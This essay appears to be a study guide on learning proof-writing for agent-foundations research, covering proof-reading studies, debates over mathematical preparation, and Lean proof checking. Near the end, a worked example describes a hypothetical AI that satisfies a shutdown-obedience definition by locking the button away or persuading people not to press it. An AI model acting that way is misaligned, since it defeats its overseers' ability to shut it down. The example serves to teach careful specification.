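Selden and Selden argue that students who can't unpack statements can't reliably check proofs either. To check a proof, a reader has to confirm that each step follows and that the steps prove the stated theorem. One of their students had to show that the product $fg$ of two functions is increasing, given that $f$, $g$ and their derivatives $f'$ and $g'$ are all negative. The student showed that $fg$ is positive, which is true but doesn't prove that it is increasing. The proof needed to show that the derivative $f'g + fg'$ is positive, which it is because each term is a product of two negative numbers.

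This is a particular problem for people who study alone, since a reader who has misread the goal will probably misread it again when checking the proof. That is a good reason to spend time on Velleman's first two chapters, even though they contain little that looks like mathematics. But the study doesn't show that those chapters would fix the problem. Its students were already taking a course on proofs, and most of their attempts still failed.

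### Explaining each line

Newcomers to agent foundations will read many more proofs than they write, at least at first. The best evidence on how to read them comes from *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014). In the training, which takes about 20 minutes, students learn to stop at each line of a proof, identify its main idea, and explain it using earlier lines or things they already know.

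In the union proof from Chapter 3, for instance, one line reads "Since $A_0 \in F$, our assumption gives $A_0 \subseteq B$." A reader could explain this line by noting that the assumption covers every set in $F$, that the previous line put $A_0$ in $F$, and that the proof uses $A_0 \subseteq B$ to get from $x \in A_0$ to the goal, $x \in B$. Repeating that $A_0$ is inside $B$ only paraphrases the line, and thinking "OK, that makes sense" doesn't explain it either.

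Hodds and colleagues ran three experiments with mathematics students at Loughborough University:

| Participants | Setting | Result for the trained group |
|---|---|---|
| 76 students from all three years | Laboratory; the control group read about the history of right-angled triangles | Average score of 18.2 out of 28, against 14.2 |
| 28 students | Laboratory, with a camera tracking their eyes | Average score of 7.56 out of 10, against 5.56; more movement between lines |
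| 107 first-year students | Two ordinary lectures; the control group read about time management | Smaller advantage, still present 20 days later |

The researchers assigned students to groups at random in the two laboratory experiments and by odd or even student number in the lectures. In the first experiment, the trained students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher, which is a very large advantage for such a short exercise. In the lectures, their advantage was 0.41 immediately after the training and 0.35 after 20 days. The lecture figures are probably a better guide to what a reader can expect at home. All three experiments tested how well students understood a proof they were given, so they don't show that the training helps anyone write one.

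The results also bear on Hartl's complaint that Velleman omits the reasons for many steps. Hodds and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students read a proof either as plain text or with recorded explanations and highlighting. The students given the explanations remembered less later, possibly because they had done less thinking of their own. Gaps may therefore help if the reader fills them. Hartl copied out solutions that were too hard to find alone, added every missing justification, and found this "highly instructive".

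Loughborough University offers the training as a self-study booklet with practice proofs. Writing about one's own work may help too. At UMBC, students in the proofs course wrote a weekly reflection on how well they had used four proof-writing skills. Those who wrote more thoughtful reflections did better in the course and later in real analysis. They had not done better in linear algebra beforehand, which makes it less likely that they were simply stronger students. The researchers don't claim the reflections caused the improvement.

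### How much of the book to do

A bridge course at Western Oregon University, taught from the second edition, spent two weeks on logic, one and a half on set theory, three on methods of proof and two on functions and relations. Induction and the role of definitions took half a week each, for a total of nine and a half weeks. At this pace, the three chapters that a reader of Halmos most needs would take about six and a half weeks. The reader can leave the chapters on relations and functions until Halmos reaches those subjects.

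Doing every exercise is probably a mistake for anyone whose aim is agent foundations. Hartl found the sequences of related exercises "too tempting to resist", and filled a large notebook before typing almost 400 pages of proofs and solutions. The work revealed many gaps in Hartl's background and left a much more solid foundation than expected, but it took much longer than planned. RAISE was more selective. One of its exercises required translating at least five sentences into logic, including one with "all", one with "some" and one with "no". Similarly, in Chapter 3 of Velleman, a reader can do a few exercises for each logical form, and more for any form where the first step still isn't obvious.

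For readers who find even the early exercises too hard, Hartl suggests two books that seem a bit easier: Joel David Hamkins's *Proof and the Art of Mathematics* and Jay Cummings's *Proofs*. Hartl would choose Steve Warner's *Pure Mathematics for Beginners* over Velleman if limited to one book, because Warner teaches proof and also covers more subjects.

It helps to decide in advance when to look at a solution. The commenter who worked through half of Velleman estimated that the book has solutions for 30% to 50% of its exercises, and Hartl also had a solutions manual. When stuck, Hartl would often read just the start of a solution, which was sometimes enough to continue. TurnTrout was stricter with Tao's book, leaving a problem after half an hour and returning to it later without ever looking up the answer.

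A reader's proof may differ from the solution and still be correct. Velleman's Lean companion lets readers check their own proofs for many of the exercises. For people who want to continue, *Maths with Coq in L1, a pedagogical experiment* (2025), a report on teaching first-year students in France with another proof checker, lists several other courses that use Lean. Heather Macbeth's *The Mechanics of Proof* teaches proof-writing through number theory, and Patrick Massot's course at Paris-Saclay uses commands that make the code resemble a very detailed written proof. Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematics in Lean* is much more advanced.

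Software works best alongside a human reader. In the first analysis course at Eindhoven University of Technology, which about 175 students register for each year, teachers use a program described in *Waterproof* (2022) to help students learn to write proofs. The students also hand in weekly homework in groups of four. People outside a university could do something similar by exchanging a few proofs a week with another learner, since a proof can look perfect to its writer and still contain errors, as the Northwestern student's lost points show.

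RAISE's first level also gives a reasonable test of when to move on. A reader who can explain how to prove each kind of statement without looking at a table has learned the main part of Velleman's method. The test should include quantifiers, which RAISE's list for the level leaves out. The reader can then try an exercise from Halmos. If they know how to begin the proof but struggle with the set theory, doing more of Halmos's exercises will probably help them more than doing more of Velleman's. Strong students may not need Velleman's book, so they can take this test before starting it.

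## How much pure mathematics a newcomer needs

Agent-foundations researchers disagree about what newcomers should study once they can write a proof. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, writes in *Study Guide* (2021) that their recommendations usually match the paths they took themselves, and he admits that his own do too.

### Breadth or depth

Wentworth says that alignment theory involves proving things, so "you definitely need to be comfortable writing proofs". Students usually learn this in a first course in analysis, which he calls "mostly-useless in practice" apart from the proof skills. He advises them to learn those skills elsewhere. He doesn't name a book for this, but Velleman's would do.

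The rest of Wentworth's guide covers linear algebra, differential equations, convex optimisation, Bayesian probability, information theory, economics, biology, control theory and more. He reasons that if a field's own tools were enough for a problem, people would already understand it, so researchers need tools from many other fields. He says the first course or two in a subject provides most of the benefit, because researchers then know what to look up. He warns against subjects that seem very general but rarely help in practice, and says a lot of high-level mathematics is like this. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

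A commenter objected that analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the fundamentals of modern mathematics, even for people with purely practical interests. Wentworth replied that these were "exactly the sort of prereqs I recommend skipping", since intermediate classes usually go over the useful parts again. He had learned the parts of measure theory he needed from mathematical finance. The commenter answered that most universities treat the three subjects as the hardest courses in a mathematics degree, not as introductions. Wentworth conceded that Harvey Mudd, the science and engineering college he attended, was probably unusual. He suggested that students elsewhere could jump straight to graduate courses, though this wouldn't suit everyone.

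A quick review of the useful parts of analysis would suit few of Velleman's readers, because it only helps someone who can already follow a proof quickly. The software developer who got stuck on Halmos couldn't yet do that.

Another commenter thought everyone should also study one or two small topics in extreme depth, and warned that people who look only at the basics may be teaching themselves to ignore details. That is a bad habit for a theorist, because a single wrong quantifier can invalidate a proof.

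Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, also prefers breadth, but within pure mathematics. In *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018), he writes that he found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. He also suggests learning enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. He considers this very similar to taking the introductory classes, because the theorems come from all over mathematics. Lawvere's theorem belongs to algebra, Banach's to analysis and Brouwer's to topology.

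Banach's theorem gives an idea of how much analysis this takes. It concerns functions that bring points closer together. Suppose $g$ maps a set of numbers to itself and there is a constant $c < 1$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$ in the set,

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le c\,|x - y|.$$

If we apply $g$ repeatedly from any starting point, each step is at most $c$ times as long as the one before, so the points get closer together, and it seems they must approach a fixed point. For example, let $g(x) = x/2 + 1/x$ on the numbers from 1 to 2, where $c = 1/2$ works. Starting from 1, the values are 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142 and so on. A fixed point satisfies $x = x/2 + 1/x$, which means $x^2 = 2$, so it is $\sqrt 2$.

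If we allow only fractions, the function still turns fractions into fractions and brings them closer together, but it has no fixed point, because $\sqrt 2$ is not a fraction. The theorem therefore also requires the set to be complete, meaning that whenever a sequence crowds together in this way, the set contains a point that the sequence approaches. A reader can get through most of the proof with Velleman's moves, but completeness is a topic for a first analysis course. The theorem doesn't need much more analysis than that, which fits Garrabrant's experience with later classes.

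Garrabrant says the fixed-point exercises aren't directly connected to AI safety, but he thinks they're quite useful preparation for agent-foundations research. He calls fixed points central to his own way of thinking about the field. Someone with a different approach might have less use for fixed points, but they are hard to avoid entirely. Wentworth expects a successful theory of agency to involve something like markets, and economists' standard proofs that markets have an equilibrium rely on fixed-point theorems.

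### When the research sets the requirements

Vanessa Kosoy asks for far more in the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), which is for people who want to work on one research programme. The programme tries to describe good agents by what they can provably learn. The background reading includes books on computational complexity, lambda calculus, functional analysis, probability based on measure theory, and category theory. The list also includes textbooks on machine learning theory and half a dozen papers on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. For many of the books, Kosoy picks out a few chapters, such as the first four of the functional analysis book.

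A simple problem from this area has a gambler facing several slot machines whose average payouts, all between 0 and 1, are unknown. The gambler's regret is the expected loss compared with playing the best machine every time. Researchers want theorems of this form:

*There is a strategy such that, for every set of machines, the average regret per play approaches zero.*

Reversing the quantifiers makes the statement trivial. For every set of machines there is a strategy with no regret, which is always playing the best machine, but the gambler doesn't know which one that is. A reader of Velleman's second chapter can see the difference. Proving the useful version also requires probability theory, to bound how often a strategy will choose a worse machine because of lucky results.

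So the two kinds of preparation are compatible. Kosoy's readers need the proof skills and then several more subjects, while someone working on cooperation between programs needs more logic and less probability. Kosoy doesn't treat the list as an entry requirement. Kosoy calls it flawed, admits to not having read every book cover to cover, and uses it with scholars at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, so at least some readers have a mentor's help.

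The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Agent Foundations Theory research guide* organises its theory track around five open problems and tells participants to start with the one that best suits their background. Participants begin with idealised agents such as AIXI, which no real computer could run, and look for where the theory fails in realistic situations. The programme wants mathematical definitions of "wanting" and "preference" that could also describe a human brain, so participants may benefit more from some neuroscience than from category theory.

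### The case for starting sooner

Some people who advise new alignment researchers think long preparation is a trap, and they cite MIRI's course recommendations and Wentworth's guide as examples of such preparation. In their view, a newcomer can get close to the frontier in six months to a year. They recommend learning linear algebra, multivariable differentiation, probability and basic machine learning very well, then picking up everything else during research.

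A critic of this advice pointed out that many researchers who have made important contributions have doctorates. The critic added that, since nobody has solved alignment, understanding the existing research may not be enough to improve on it. Another person replied that if very powerful AI is only two or three years away, two years of preparation would use up most of the time left. This part of the dispute is about how soon such AI will arrive.

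Wentworth disagreed in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argued that most alignment researchers work on easy problems because they can show results on them, and that making progress on the hard ones takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc". He meant the level rather than the qualification, as he has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study.

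His evidence is mostly his impression of researchers he has met. One LessWrong reviewer said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS scholars, and that much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found much of the essay insightful but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity, provided they had developed good research taste.

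A more basic objection is that the important ideas may not need mathematics. One writer on LessWrong expected the key insight to fit into a few sentences of plain English, and would have been shocked if understanding it took Cantor's diagonal argument. The writer argued that people could have had the idea of breeding tamer sheep long before anyone could explain heredity. Someone replied that this was true, but that breeding is slow and guarantees nothing, and that the same was true of AI. At one conference, about five papers proposed defences against inputs designed to fool neural networks, and other researchers had broken all of them before the conference began. The first writer then partly agreed that mathematics would help people find out whether the insight was right, even if it might not produce it.

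The Prisoner's Dilemma result supports both of them. Anybody could have thought of the rule "Cooperate if you can prove that the other program will", but it is hard to guess whether two programs that follow it will cooperate or both give up and defect. Löb's theorem settles the question, and its usual proof depends on a diagonal argument.

Other critics wanted newcomers to learn about working AI systems first. In 2014, a programmer who was trying to build a general AI at home told Soares that MIRI's research was irrelevant to the project, and offered an analogy from search algorithms. If there are $b$ choices at each step and the goal is $k$ steps away, a search from the start checks about $b^k$ paths. Searching from both ends and meeting in the middle takes only about $2b^{k/2}$. With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 paths instead of a million. The programmer argued that theorists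 should likewise work backwards from designs that people can build.

Soares replied that MIRI wasn't searching for a design yet, because nobody could say formally what a "friendly" AI was. His answer was reasonable when AI systems could do little that resembled pursuing goals. It is weaker now that researchers can watch AI agents work on long tasks and see where a proposed definition of an agent doesn't fit. Wentworth also recommends that even theorists get practical experience with machine learning, because current systems provide "data" on agency.

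None of these objections is a strong reason to skip Velleman's early chapters, which take only a few weeks. They are much stronger reasons against putting off all research until one has finished Kosoy's list.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and computers generally do that checking.

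A day later, the community that maintains Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, certified the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports three findings, all made by software: the code compiles, several independent checkers accept the proof, and two separate tools confirm that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that one checker finished the whole proof in under half an hour.

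The remaining check was whether Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and that took experts in Lean and number theory. In ordinary notation, with $\zeta$ for Riemann's zeta function, the statement is:

$$\text{for every complex } s,\ \text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \ne 1 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\},\ \text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The exceptions need care. The zeta function equals zero at every negative even number, so the statement would be false and unprovable if it didn't exclude them. Adding a condition that no $s$ satisfies would be a worse mistake, because the statement would then be true only because it applied to nothing, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

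Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that people should rely on the software to check the answer, but examine the question themselves. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

An example closer to agent foundations is an AI with a shutdown button. A researcher might define obedience like this:

$$\text{for every time } t,\ \text{if someone presses the button at } t,\ \text{then the AI is off at } t+1.$$

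This looks right, but an AI that locks the button away satisfies it. If nobody ever presses the button, the "if" part is always false, which makes the whole statement true. Lean agrees:

```
example (Pressed Off : Nat → Prop) (never : ∀ t, ¬ Pressed t) :
    ∀ t, Pressed t → Off (t + 1) :=
  fun t h => absurd h (never t)
```

The first line assumes that nobody ever presses the button, the second states the definition, and the third proves it. The proof has no mistakes.

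Velleman's habit of negating a statement and writing the result in positive form exposes the problem. The AI disobeys only if there is a time when someone presses the button and the AI stays on, so anything that stops people from pressing it counts as obedience. Changing "presses" to "tries to press" fixes the case of the locked button, but an AI that talks everyone out of trying still counts as obedient. A researcher can keep revising the definition this way for some time, and at each stage Lean will confirm whatever follows from the current version.

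Published work already shows a gap between what Lean has checked and what readers might assume it has. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains which tests such code needs before anyone relies on it. According to a passage from the blog that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could have assumed that Lean had checked the paper's main result.

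### Whether to learn proof by hand

There is now a good case for spending less time on proof exercises, because a newcomer who can state a conjecture precisely may soon have little reason to spend a weekend proving it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, worry that rushing to translate mathematics into Lean would do lasting damage, but they agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

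Miranda thinks people still have to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but not every line of the proof. If that is right, Velleman's first two chapters have become more valuable, and filling a large notebook with solutions, as Hartl did, less valuable. People would also still have to work out the full logical structure of a statement, which Selden and Selden's students nearly always failed to do.

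Miranda's argument works best when the statement is short, as it is for Fermat's Last Theorem. A precise description of a safe AI might be enormous. One commenter on LessWrong suggested that people might need software to write it down, and that checking the description could then be as hopeless as reading 17 million lines of proof. Agent-foundations research is partly an attempt to avoid this by finding definitions simple enough for people to understand.

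In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They write that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and that years of training also teach people to come up with new questions. If so, a student who gets an AI to do Velleman's exercises gets the answers without developing the skills the exercises are meant to build.

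Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, or even as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could work out what an AI's proof means in the same way.

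Neither side offers evidence about beginners. The medallists were mainly concerned with research, and the mathematicians in Nguyen's groups would already know how to prove things. Neither side cites a study of whether someone can learn to judge definitions without having written proofs.

Writing some proofs by hand may still be useful because it can expose a missing assumption, as the shutdown button example shows. Suppose the researcher tries to prove that the AI turns off whenever people want it to. The proof starts with an arbitrary time at which someone wants the AI off, and the next step requires that person to press the button, but the givens don't include the assumption that they can. An AI could find the same gap, but only if somebody thought to ask it for that theorem instead of the one Lean had already accepted.
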